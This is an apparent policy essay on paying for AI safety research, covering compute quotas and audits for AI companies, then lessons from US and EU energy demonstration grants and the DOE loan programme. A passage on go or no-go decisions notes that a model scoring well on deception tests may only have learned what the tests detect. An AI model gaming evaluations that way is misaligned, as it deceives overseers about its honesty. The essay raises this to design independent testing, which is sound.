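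The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed minimums for how AI companies use their compute. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including developing stronger models. A government would adjust the minimums based on measurements of the models' capabilities. The group's main aim is to slow AI development, and supporting safety research is one part of the plan. The group drafted its ideas in about a week and calls them tentative.

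A smaller demand might be easier to win. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit now to devoting 25 percent of their computing power to safety, starting only when AI scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety accounts for roughly 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. That comparison is weak, because a plant's builders already know which safety equipment to buy. Delaying the commitment's start makes it easier for companies to accept, but a company could still abandon it later.

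Any of these rules would need reliable accounts of how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such accounts could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours and the code or model involved.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into those that advance capability and those that don't, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit.
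3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not advancing capability.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where false statements carry a legal penalty, such as in their financial disclosures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, adds a rough estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid rise in ability as AI improves AI) by a year. They are not very confident in any single detail of the plan. They also use illustrative numbers to show how a company's compute might change under a somewhat looser cap.

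| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that does not advance capability | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 45 points taken from capability research, 32 go to customers, 7 go to other research, which includes safety, and the rest go to customer use that later feeds into training. A cap on capability research can therefore slow a company down without adding much computing power for alignment research, so a funder who wants that research would also need a minimum share for safety research.

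Audited accounts could help even without a law. A company could commit compute on condition that its rivals did the same, and withdraw if the accounts showed they had cheated. Without verified disclosures, such a contract is useless because nobody can see who has contributed.

### Sorting safety from capability

These schemes depend on someone deciding which work counts as safety research, and a company has a strong incentive to choose whichever labels help it meet its quota.

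Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies rename or reshape projects to get around it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, which would be impossible to game but would leave companies no room to do safety research under a cap. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow exceptions, but they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They do not expect a perfect boundary, and they largely ignore jobs that use little compute.

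Dean and Larsen likewise count work with both safety and capability benefits as capability research. This suits a donor worried about additionality, but some useful safety methods also make models more capable, and a company could drop them in favour of less useful work that counts towards its quota.

Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check that a company had published all the code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether a project was really about safety. A company that used this compute to build a better product would be giving its method to competitors, so it would have less reason to cheat.

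A company could still hide compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors must check whether the jobs they can see match the company's report, and whether the company is using other chips they cannot see. Anthropic is fairly optimistic about the second check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

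Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating would defeat their basic method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of a company's total compute, the method is accurate enough to enforce a cap on capability research, where companies would have to cut tens of percentage points. But it could not verify safety research that takes only 4 percent of the total, as in their example, because the error would be larger than the amount being measured. A funder buying a small amount of safety compute would need a separate record of those jobs.

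Trade secrets would also make outside audits harder. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. A total for safety compute is much less sensitive, and Anthropic has already published one. But to check the total, an auditor has to look at individual projects, which companies most want to keep secret.

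### Who should give up the compute

Gan's model compares two ways a company can get more compute for safety research: taking it from customers or taking it from capability research. At the start, the company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for serving customers and 5 percent for safety research. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

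During those months there is a risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk builds up with every month that a dangerous model exists, and the rest comes from each advance in capability, however quickly it happens. Knowledge from safety research reduces both parts and helps for longer if gained early, which is one reason a pledge needs a schedule.

If customers give up the compute, each new level of capability arrives on the original date, but customers get less service until the period ends. If capability research gives it up, stronger models arrive later. Researchers then have more time to learn before each advance, but people also live longer with each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. The slowdown is smaller than the cut in compute, because the model assumes

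speed of progress ∝ (compute for capability research)^½

so halving the compute reduces the speed to about 71 percent. Moving 10 points from capability research to safety would triple the safety share and slow progress by about 11 percent at first.

Gan then asks which source of compute reduces more risk for each unit of service that customers lose. The answer depends on how many chips can switch to serving customers after the 18 months, when the company no longer needs capability research. If all of them can, the customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent. Delaying that increase would deprive customers of a lot of service, so they lose less by giving up some compute now. If the chips can't switch, the share stays at 45 percent, customers lose little from delay, and capability research should contribute too. In the baseline, the answer changes at a customer share of 63.5 percent after the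 period ends.

In the baseline, a regulator may also take at most about two months' worth of service from customers, and no advance in capability may be delayed by more than a year. Within those limits, taking compute from customers and using much of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. In both cases, the best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

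These percentages depend on assumed starting risks of 75 and 25 percent and an assumed rate at which safety research reduces them, so they are not forecasts. The model assumes, for instance, that learning depends on the share of compute given to safety, not the amount. A large company and a small one that each gave 5 percent would then learn equally fast, which is unlikely if some experiments need a frontier-scale training run. The results show how the choice of source affects risk under these assumptions, but a funder cannot use them to estimate how much risk a given amount of compute would remove.

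The advice to take compute from customers is also fragile. It reverses once more than 64 percent of compute goes to research. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that company, capability research would be the better source even if customers could later use every chip it freed. Taking more compute from customers also reverses the advice, because each further cut in service hurts them more.

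Gan's results do support one feature of the proposals for minimum shares. A regulator that fixes a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little compared with one that knows from the start. This holds only if the safety work does not also advance capability. If it advances capability a lot, the loss from the same share can be very different, so the classification problem remains even in a model with a perfectly informed auditor.

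### What a fixed share buys

A promised share of computing power measures spending, not results. A company could fill a quota with large, repetitive experiments and learn very little, while another made more progress with a few good researchers and theory that needs little compute. Anthropic's point that safety research often needs less compute is an argument against setting a single target for every company. The usual reply is that nobody has a good measure of progress in alignment, so spending is the best thing to count for now. That is reasonable for a minimum share meant to stop companies neglecting the work, but less convincing for a funder choosing between projects, who can at least ask independent researchers whether they learned anything from the last year's experiments.

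A minimum share would also leave part of the public-good problem unsolved. If a rule made each of the five companies in the earlier example spend $40 million on safety, none of them could wait for the others to pay. But each would probably run its own $40 million project, and nobody would run the $200 million one. They might even unknowingly repeat each other's experiments.

The publication rule proposed by Lifland and colleagues would let each company build on the others' results, but it would not oblige them to combine their chips for a single large run. Outsiders could read the code but might not be able to repeat experiments on private models. A company that published alone would also give rivals any capability gains hidden in its safety work. A government could remove that disadvantage by applying the rule to every company at once, and it could let several companies meet their minimums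 through one shared project.

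## Government grants for first-of-a-kind energy plants

For about fifty years, energy departments have offered cost-shared grants for large demonstration projects. The company that builds the plant owns it and keeps whatever it earns, and in return for the grant the public gets knowledge that the rest of the industry can use.

### How a cost-shared grant works

In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) awards most of these grants, and in 2021 it created the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations (OCED) to manage the largest ones. The process starts with a competition. *Decisionmaking for Demonstration Projects* (Bergman, Krupnick and colleagues, 2023) describes one for $8 billion in grants to hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks of hydrogen producers and users. Applicants sent in short concept notes, and DOE advised each whether to submit a full application. Reviewers then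 scored the full applications on technical merit, finances, work plan, management and benefits to local people. Officials could also consider other aims in choosing the winners, such as a good mix of projects.

The winner has to pay part of the project's cost, known as the cost share. OCED usually asks for at least 50 percent, and some companies pay about 90 percent, according to *Department of Energy* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. The cost share makes public money go further. It also screens applicants, because a company that must risk $200 million of its own money is less likely to propose a plant it doesn't believe in. Hart found that the ratios cluster around arbitrary levels set by Congress, and would rather they vary with each project's risk.

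DOE releases the money in phases. Suppose a plant costs $400 million and the government pays half of every phase.

| Phase | Total cost | Government pays | Government's total loss if the project stops after this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Engineering and permits | $60 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| Construction | $280 million | $140 million | $180 million |
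| First operation | $40 million | $20 million | $200 million |

After each phase, DOE decides whether the project continues. The company must have met its milestones, but DOE may still stop paying "in its sole discretion", and the company has no right to money for the next phase. Most of the spending happens during construction, so the decision just before it matters most. In the example, stopping then saves the government $160 million of its $200 million. For awards above $100 million, OCED planned an independent check of the design and cost estimate at that point, so that the officials who had managed the project would not be the only ones judging it.

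The last condition is a duty to share lessons from the project. The DOE Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations promised in its *Multi-Year Program Plan* (2023) to share technical and cost data from its plants so that private investors could judge the next ones. At a workshop held by Bergman and colleagues, participants said developers would prefer to keep their innovations proprietary, and some thought that many developers put little effort into passing knowledge on. DOE was also secretive about the hydrogen hubs. Bergman and colleagues had to file a freedom of information request to get the public's comments on the programme, and they knew of only two of the 79 applicants that had released their concept notes.

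### Evidence from 511 projects

For *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support*, Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus (2018) collected data on 511 demonstration projects in nine areas, including nuclear power, wind, steel, cement, synthetic fuels and carbon capture. They recorded each project's timing, purpose and size, and how much of its cost the public paid.

The public share varied widely, even within one technology. *Valley of Death, Technology Pork Barrel, and support for large demonstration projects* (Chiappinelli, 2016) presented an early version of the study with 270 projects, in which the share was mostly between 40 and 80 percent. The study is sometimes quoted as giving a median of 64 percent. That fits the range, but it may be a mix-up with the median project cost of $64 million that *More and Better* (2020), a report from the American technology think tank ITIF,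 takes from the same research. The early version also suggested that governments were paying a growing share, but *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations* (Nemet, 2023), which covered all 511 projects, found no statistically significant trend.

The clearest lesson is Nemet's conclusion that a technology needs a series of increasingly large demonstrations, so that each can use what was learned from the last. Nuclear power needed about 15 years of demonstrations to reach small commercial plants, and another ten to reach large ones. A follow-up study of carbon capture, which Nemet co-wrote, supports this, finding that each additional million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year of planned capacity raised a plant's risk of cancellation or suspension by nearly half. Large projects may differ from small ones in other ways too, so size may not explain all of that increase. But *Analysis of Federally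 Funded Demonstration Projects*, an older RAND study by Baer, Johnson and Merrow, also found that large projects with heavy federal funding were especially prone to difficulty.

A project that works technically can still fail when market prices change. European carbon-capture projects came along just as the price of emitting carbon collapsed, and American ones that sold carbon dioxide to oil producers suffered when oil became cheap. In the early data set, the technologies that succeeded were those that improved fast enough to survive the next fall in the oil price.

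None of this shows how much a demonstration achieves, because the 511 projects have no comparison group of similar technologies that were never demonstrated. *Do Pilot and Demonstration Projects Work?* (2018) comes closer by comparing green building across places, technologies and periods, with and without demonstrations nearby. It estimates that demonstrations raised adoption by 12 percent. That is decent evidence for a cheap technology that builders can visit and copy, but weak evidence for a reactor.

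### The technology pork barrel

Linda Cohen and Roger Noll made the best-known argument against these grants in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). They studied large federal projects, mostly from the 1970s and early 1980s, and concluded that politics pushes such programmes towards high costs and poor performance. A large plant brings jobs to a politician's district, so politicians want to start it whatever its technical merits. Applicants know this and start by quoting a low price. By the time the price rises, the jobs already exist, and the same politicians defend them.

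The Clinch River breeder reactor shows how long a government can keep funding a plant after the case for it has weakened. A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, which looked valuable around 1970, when planners expected uranium to run short. Congress backed a demonstration plant in Tennessee. By 1972 its expected cost was about $700 million, and electricity companies had pledged roughly $257 million. Over the next decade the estimate passed $3 billion, while orders for new nuclear plants almost stopped and uranium stayed plentiful. President Carter tried to cancel the project in 1977, but Congress kept funding it until the Senate refused further money in October 1983. By then the government had spent well over $1 billion, and the reactor was never built.

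The companies pledged a fixed sum, which is a serious flaw in a cost share. The sum would have covered 37 percent of a $700 million plant but only about 8 percent of a $3.2 billion one. The companies therefore had little reason to stop the project as costs rose, since taxpayers would bear nearly all of the increase.

Some demonstrations have gone better. From the 1970s, the government and gas companies tested ways to extract gas from shale in a series of projects, including the first massive hydraulic fracture in 1977 and a multistage horizontal one in 1986. Shale now supplies most American gas. ITIF treats the shale program as the exception in a disappointing history, and the program followed the gradual path that Nemet recommends. Hart's study of 53 projects from 2009 to 2011 is also more hopeful than Cohen and Noll. DOE was more willing to end weak projects than it had been in the 1970s,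 although Hart warns that the conditions that made this possible may not last.

### Three American carbon-capture plants

Carbon capture projects tested DOE's new discipline. The technology separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust so it can be stored underground. Most of the funding went to coal plants.

FutureGen began in 2003 as a plan for a new plant that would turn coal into gas, capture the carbon and produce hydrogen. The Bush administration withdrew in 2008 as cost estimates climbed. A year later, the Obama administration revived the project as a simpler conversion of an existing plant in Illinois, the president's home state. The stimulus law required DOE to spend the project's stimulus money by September 2015, but permits and private finance came slowly. DOE withdrew that year, after spending about $130 million. Without the deadline, politicians might have put off the decision.

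Southern Company did build its Kemper plant in Mississippi, which was meant to turn low-grade coal into gas and capture about two thirds of the carbon. The company went straight from a small test facility to a plant of almost 600 megawatts, and the cost rose from under $3 billion to about $7.5 billion. In 2017 it gave up on the coal equipment and ran the plant on natural gas. Federal grants came to roughly $400 million, and Southern's shareholders absorbed most of the overrun. Capping the grant left taxpayers much better protected than at Clinch River, but they got little for their money beyond a lesson about the risk of scaling up too fast.

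Petra Nova, the technical success, fitted carbon capture to part of an existing Texas coal plant for about $1 billion and opened on schedule in 2017. S&P Global (2021) gives DOE's contribution as $195 million. The owners sold the carbon dioxide to push more oil out of an ageing field, so the business depended on the oil price. They shut the equipment down in May 2020 after the price fell. E&E News' *DOE risks wasting ‘significant funds’ on CCS* notes that it was the country's only large carbon-capture project on a coal plant. It restarted in 2023 under its Japanese co-owner. Although the equipment worked, other coal companies did not rush to copy it.

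GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021), the best-known audit of these programmes, covers $1.1 billion that DOE had put into 11 projects since 2009. It excludes Kemper, whose grant came from an earlier round. Eight of the projects were at coal plants and received nearly $684 million, but only Petra Nova reached operation. Two of the three projects at industrial sites were built. GAO blamed most of the coal failures on external factors that made coal power less profitable.

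GAO also found that senior DOE managers told staff to bypass cost controls to help struggling projects, and that DOE kept supporting some projects that had missed key milestones. DOE spent nearly $472 million on four plants that were never built, although it had planned to risk only about $175 million on them. Phased funding would have prevented well over half of the loss, but only if officials had been willing to use it.

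### Two European funds

The European Union tried to solve the same problem by paying for results. It financed its NER 300 programme by selling 300 million emission permits. The programme paid mainly after a plant had started, based on how much clean energy it produced or how much carbon it stored. A project could get money earlier if its national government guaranteed repayment, but few governments were keen to do this.

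Such a grant protects the public because a plant that never runs costs it almost nothing. But the company must still raise all the money for construction, and if the plant fails, it loses the grant too. The grant increases the reward for success without making the risky stage easier to finance. Permit prices also fell sharply after 2011, which shrank the fund and made capturing carbon less valuable.

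NER 300 produced poor results for the largest plants. According to *Demonstrating climate mitigation technologies* (2018), wind and solar projects succeeded, bioenergy had a mixed record, and no carbon-capture project reached a final investment decision. The article attributes the poor results to rules that disadvantaged large projects and to climate policies that gave companies too little reason to want the technology. The European Court of Auditors' *Demonstrating carbon capture and storage and innovative renewables at commercial scale* (2018) similarly found that the programme's funding model had not effectively reduced the projects' risk and that the selection process was too complex.

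Paying earlier would not have been enough. A sister programme, the European Energy Programme for Recovery, gave ordinary grants and helped offshore wind, but it didn't get carbon capture into use either. Morgan (2018) reports in *Post-mortem* that the two programmes had €3.7 billion available, and that investors stayed away because of weak coordination and the lack of a long-term strategy.

The Innovation Fund, which replaced NER 300, is funded by the same kind of permit sales. It can pay up to 40 percent of a grant at agreed milestones before the plant is running, so the public takes more risk than under NER 300. It pays the rest as the company shows that the plant is cutting emissions.

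The EU Innovation Fund's first large round, in 2021, offered about €1.1 billion to seven projects. One recipient, the energy company Stockholm Exergi, decided in March 2025 to build a plant that will capture carbon from burning wood waste. Another, the Finnish refiner Neste, dropped a large hydrogen project at Porvoo in October 2024, citing market conditions. Early payment probably helps a company that is close to investing, but it can't create customers for hydrogen.

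### The cancelled American grants

By then, the United States had begun a much larger programme. Congress gave DOE about $27 billion for large demonstration projects between 2022 and 2026. Of this, $21.5 billion had no expiry date, so DOE did not need to ask for it again each year. By November 2025, OCED had committed more than $18 billion to about 100 projects.

In May and October 2025, under the new administration, DOE announced that it was terminating 35 of the projects, worth up to $6.4 billion. In its May letters to companies, DOE cited high costs, technical failings and a poor fit with its priorities. Some recipients said the letters contained errors. GAO could not judge who was right, because DOE had not provided the analysis behind its decisions.

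OCED also lost most of its ability to supervise the remaining projects. Its staff fell from 285 to 42 between January and June 2025, and the team for independent assessments had no one left. Of the 36 company invoices GAO checked, OCED had approved only six within its 30-day limit. One company asked for its go or no-go review in November 2024. OCED told it in March to proceed, but by July had still not sent the contract change. Such delays can end a hydrogen project, which must start construction before 2028 to qualify for a federal tax credit.

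Courts have reversed a small part of the cancellations. On 12 January 2026, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that DOE had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by choosing which grants to cancel largely according to how states had voted in 2024. *Court says Trump admin illegally blocked billions in clean energy grants* (Daly, 2026) puts the cancelled grants at $7.6 billion, but the case covered only seven grants to six plaintiffs (Windtech International, 2026). On 11 June, Mehta overturned the cancellation of 11 more grants, worth $82.1 million according to ExchangeMonitor's *Federal judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of several clean energy grants* (2026). Utility Dive reports that all 11 came from DOE's energy efficiency and renewables office, so the ruling did not restore any OCED project. Together, the two rulings cover 18 of the 321 awards cancelled in October, a total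 given in E&E News' *Court reinstates DOE grant funding in blue states*.

The legal argument is also narrow. It worked because DOE had treated similar projects differently depending on how their states voted. A government that cancelled an entire programme, or gave technical reasons for each decision, would be harder to challenge. Companies also signed contracts that let DOE end a project after any phase. The clause is meant for stopping bad projects, which Cohen and Noll thought officials would rarely do, but a new government can easily use it to cancel good projects too.

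Congress gave the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations (OCED) no new money for 2026, as the Department of Energy (DOE) had proposed, and took back whatever OCED's industrial programme had not yet legally obligated. DOE had committed about $5.1 billion under that programme and obligated about $4.5 billion. Billions more remain available for demonstrations because the original money never expires. That protects projects if Congress does not renew the funding, but not if DOE no longer wants to spend it.

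### What cancellation does to the next partner

GAO warns that private companies "may reconsider future partnerships with the federal government". Nobody has yet measured how many will, but the $400 million plant shows why they might. Suppose the finished plant is worth $230 million to its owner, who pays $200 million and gains $30 million. If the government withdraws halfway, the owner has spent $100 million on something that is worth nothing. With p as the chance of withdrawal, the owner's expected gain in millions of dollars is

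30 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

which is positive only if p is below 23 percent. DOE announced the termination of about 35 percent of OCED's projects. A company that expected the same rate in future would refuse the offer, unless the government raised its grant from $200 million to about $219 million.

This is a simplified case. Many of the cancelled projects were still in early phases, where companies had less to lose, and DOE confirmed two advanced nuclear projects while it cancelled others. Nuclear companies may therefore feel safer than hydrogen companies. But political popularity is then still part of the investment decision, and a technology can easily take ten years to develop, a period that can span three presidencies.

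Moving grant money out of government accounts in advance protects it only partly. The Environmental Protection Agency had placed about $20 billion for clean-energy lending in accounts at a private bank, where the recipients could draw on it. The agency froze and then terminated the awards in early 2025. JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled against the agency in August 2026. By then, the recipients who won had spent about a year and a half in a dispute over the money.

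### A demonstration for alignment research

The closest equivalent to a first full-size plant would be a pair of frontier-scale training runs, one with an alignment method that already works on small models and one without it. The public would learn whether the method still works at that scale, how much computing power it takes and whether it makes the model less capable. Changes to pretraining are a natural candidate for such a test.

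Nemet's advice to scale up gradually would suit this work well. A programme might spend $200,000 on its first test, then $2 million, $20 million and $200 million on the next three. The first three tests would cost $22.2 million together, about a tenth of the full programme, and a funder could stop after any of them. Training runs last months, so scaling up could go much faster than it did for nuclear power. It would also need to, because a result about this year's models may not apply well to models three years from now, and would lose much of its value during a year-long grant process.

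However, a go or no-go decision would be harder to make for alignment research than for an energy plant. A plant's electricity output is easy to measure, but a model that scores well on tests for deception may be honest or may have learned what the tests detect. The funder would need separate testers whose methods the developers had not seen during training, and should be prepared for the testers to disagree.

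The cost share is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, a $200 million alignment project was worth $60 million to each of five companies. Each would pay at most 30 percent of the cost, so none would apply alone for a grant that required a 50 percent share, or $100 million. Two companies could split that share and each come out $10 million ahead, whereas four had to cooperate without a grant. But each would still prefer to be one of the other three, which would gain $60 million without paying.

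Companies would probably want to contribute computing power rather than cash, so they and the funder would have to agree on a price for it. If a company values its chip use at $100 million in a $200 million project, but that use costs it only $50 million, it is paying a third of the actual $150 million cost instead of half. Chips that a company can't spare, however, cost it more than their rental price. An independent auditor would need to check the price and the hours used.

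A company's willingness to help pay for an energy plant suggests that the plant may one day make money, but in alignment research it may only show that the work has high capability spillover and that the company would have done it anyway. A rule that companies must always pay 50 percent would therefore favour the projects that least need public help. A government could instead ask companies to pay a small share of the cost, perhaps 10 percent, where the results would have no commercial use, and a large share where they would improve a product. This would require judging the commercial value of the results before the work began.

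Alignment research grants need stricter publication terms than energy grants have had. A finding that a popular method fails on strong models would greatly help every other developer, but it might embarrass the company that found it. Anthropic published such a result when its agents' best method brought no significant improvement to Claude Sonnet 4, but that was a cheap test of an experimental idea, and the company was free not to publish. A grant could specify before training starts which measurements the company must release, and the funder could withhold the last payment until an independent team has the data. The company could keep details of how to build a stronger model private, but it would have to release the size of the safety effect, even if it was zero.

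Even a well-documented success might change little. Petra Nova worked, but few coal companies wanted another plant like it because they had no good reason to pay for carbon capture. AI companies would likewise have no good reason to adopt a safety method that used a lot of computing power and won no customers, unless a law or an agreement among them required it.

Political reversal threatens a single training run less than a power plant, because the government could approve, pay for and finish the run within one budget cycle. A ten-year programme of alignment theory would span several budget cycles, so it would also need a funder outside government that could keep the researchers employed through at least a year or two of cancelled payments.

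## The US energy loan programme, from Solyndra to Tesla

Unlike a grant, a loan is repaid if the plant it finances earns enough, so the government has to budget only for the part it expects to lose. Congress set up a loan programme on this principle in 2005, and the Department of Energy (DOE) made its first loan in 2009. The programme is famous for one failure, the solar manufacturer Solyndra, and one success, the carmaker Tesla.

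### How a guarantee works

Few banks will lend to an untested plant, because the bank earns only interest if the plant works and can lose the whole loan if it doesn't. A loan guarantee moves most or all of that loss to the government. The Department of Energy's *Title 17 Energy Financing Program Overview* (2026) describes two versions. In the first, the Federal Financing Bank, an arm of the Treasury, lends the money and DOE guarantees all of it, so this is in effect a government loan. In the second, a commercial bank lends and DOE guarantees up to 90 percent. The bank can still lose the rest, so it has a reason to check the borrower.

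Suppose a plant costs $500 million, and its owners put in $100 million and borrow $400 million. The plant fails and is sold for $150 million. The lender has first claim on that money, so the owners lose their whole investment, and the lender is still owed $250 million. Under a full guarantee, taxpayers bear all of that loss. Under a 90 percent guarantee, taxpayers bear $225 million and the lender bears $25 million, if they split the sale price 90 to 10.

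The Department of Energy's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation* sets out how a company gets a loan:

1. The company applies, and DOE checks that the project is eligible.
2. DOE and outside advisers examine the technology and finances and negotiate terms.
3. DOE offers a conditional commitment, which lists what the company must still do.
4. Both sides sign the final contract.
5. DOE releases the money in instalments, reviews the borrower's finances before each one, and monitors the project until the company has repaid the loan.

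### Budgeting for losses in advance

Before 1990, a guarantee cost nothing in the federal budget until the borrower failed, which made guarantees look free. The Federal Credit Reform Act changed this. An agency must now estimate its loss over the life of each loan and set that amount aside at the start. The amount is the credit subsidy cost, and in simplified form it is

credit subsidy cost = loan × (chance of default × share not recovered − fees)

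with every amount in today's money. Take a $100 million loan with a 20 percent chance of default. If DOE would recover half the money after a default and charges 2 percent in fees, the cost is

$100 million × (0.20 × 0.50 − 0.02) = $8 million

At that rate, $100 million of public money supports $1.25 billion of loans. As grants, it would support $100 million.

GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) explains how DOE estimates the loss it expects on each loan. DOE gives the borrower a credit rating and looks up how often companies with that rating have defaulted. Ten years into a 25-year loan, a borrower rated BB+, just below investment grade, may have an 11 percent chance of default, and one rated CCC may have a 60 percent chance. Either Congress or the borrower then pays the credit subsidy cost. DOE repeats the estimate every year, and if the expected loss has grown, the Treasury covers the increase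 without a new vote in Congress.

A research organisation with nothing to sell would look very different to a lender.

| | Energy plant | Research organisation with no revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of default | 20% | 95% |
| Share recovered after default | 50% | 5% |
| Fees | 2% | 2% |
| Credit subsidy cost | $8 million | $88 million |

If the research organisation had to pay this cost itself, it would pay $88 million to borrow $100 million. If the government paid, it would in effect be making a grant with extra, expensive administration. According to GAO, running the loan programmes cost about $312 million between 2008 and 2014, and more than 70 percent of that went on support services such as contractors.

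### The borrowers

By November 2014, DOE had about $28 billion of loans and guarantees supporting 30 projects, and five had defaulted. Two of the five were solar manufacturers, two were carmakers and one was an energy storage project. Most of the solar and wind farms had signed long contracts to sell their electricity before they borrowed, whereas the manufacturers had to win customers at an uncertain market price.

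Solyndra received a $535 million loan guarantee in 2009 to build a factory for tube-shaped solar panels that didn't need expensive silicon. Silicon and ordinary panels from China then became cheap. Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011 after drawing nearly all the money, and taxpayers recovered almost none of it.

DOE limited its losses on two other borrowers by stopping payments early. Abound Solar had drawn about $70 million of a $400 million guarantee when it failed in 2012. Fisker, which made luxury hybrid cars, had drawn $192 million of a $529 million loan when DOE froze payments over missed targets. DOE later sold Fisker's debt and lost about $139 million.

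Tesla borrowed $465 million in 2010 to produce its Model S, and PV Tech's *Solyndra who?* notes that it repaid the loan nine years early, in 2013. O'Dell Dean and Urecki's *Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE's Loan Programs* reports that DOE also put $4.6 billion into the country's first five photovoltaic solar farms larger than 100 megawatts. Private lenders then financed many more such farms without a guarantee. The first five probably helped by giving banks a record to study, but the loans weren't the only cause, because panel prices were also falling steeply.

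The largest early loans, about $12 billion in total, went to the owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia to build the first new American reactors in three decades. The reactors started up about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. DOE has not lost money on the loans, because the main borrower is a regulated electricity company that can pass much of the cost on to its customers. A borrower can therefore repay in full even when its project has gone badly.

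Crescent Dunes, a Nevada plant that stored the sun's heat in molten salt, had a contract to sell its electricity but kept breaking down. Fox News' *Crescent Dunes solar plant sold for $7M with estimated $507M loss* reports that the plant, which had a $737 million loan guarantee, has been through two bankruptcies. DOE's recorded losses rose by only $232 million in the 2021 fiscal year, when it settled its claim. The $507 million estimate probably includes a separate cash grant from the Treasury.

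### What the loss rate leaves out

The Department of Energy's *Returning to a Growing Portfolio* gives the programme's totals for September 2022, and the department's more recent presentation gives them for February 2026.

| | September 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid out | $31.6 billion | $50.9 billion |
| Principal repaid | $13.7 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Actual and expected losses | $1.04 billion | $1.03 billion |
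| Losses as a share of money paid out | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Solyndra accounts for about half of the losses. The loss rate fell after 2022 because DOE paid out another $19 billion while losses stayed the same. Those new loans have had little time to fail, and DOE can be slow to record a loss. Its recorded losses rose by $534 million in fiscal 2017, six years after Solyndra went bankrupt, and that amount matches Solyndra's loan. Losses are about 5.5 percent of the money that borrowers have either repaid or lost. That rate is probably too high, since many sound loans still have decades to run, but it is a useful upper figure to compare with the official 2 percent.

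Defenders also point to the interest that borrowers have paid. ClearPath's *Energy Dominance Financing 101* subtracts losses from this interest and calls the result a net gain for taxpayers, which leaves out what the government pays to borrow the money it lends. GAO corrected the same mistake in 2015, after journalists had described $5 billion of expected interest as profit. At the time, DOE estimated that its loans would cost taxpayers $2.21 billion over their lifetime, though a programme can be worth that cost.

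### Why Tesla's success earned only interest

The Department of Energy could have lost up to $465 million on its loan to Tesla, and it charged interest at roughly the Treasury's own borrowing rate. Tesla's value later passed $1 trillion, but a loan entitles the lender only to repayment with interest, not to a share of that value.

DOE did have a small claim on Tesla's success. The contract let it buy about 3.1 million shares at roughly $7.54 each, but only from 2018 and only if Tesla still owed money. Tesla repaid in May 2013, and the right lapsed. It had sold new shares that month at $92.24. At that price, DOE's option would have been worth

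3.1 million × ($92.24 − $7.54) ≈ $260 million

or about half of what taxpayers lost on Solyndra. The option was meant to encourage early repayment, and it worked.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that a government that covers the losses when companies fail should also own shares in those that succeed, so that the gains from one company like Tesla can cover the losses from several like Solyndra. One objection is that a government with shares in a carmaker may write weaker safety rules to protect it. Another is that strong companies will borrow elsewhere if DOE asks for shares, leaving the programme with weaker borrowers. Many supporters of the programme also think it doesn't need to make a profit, because the public benefits from cleaner technology whoever owns the company.

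DOE has moved towards Mazzucato's position. In 2025 it renegotiated a $2.26 billion loan to Lithium Americas, which is building a mine in Nevada, and obtained the right to 5 percent of the company and 5 percent of its joint venture with General Motors.

A share in a research organisation that sells nothing would be worthless, however well the research went. A funder could instead ask for shares in an AI company that benefits from the research, but the funder would then have a financial reason to keep quiet if the researchers found a problem with that company's models.

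### Did the borrowers need help?

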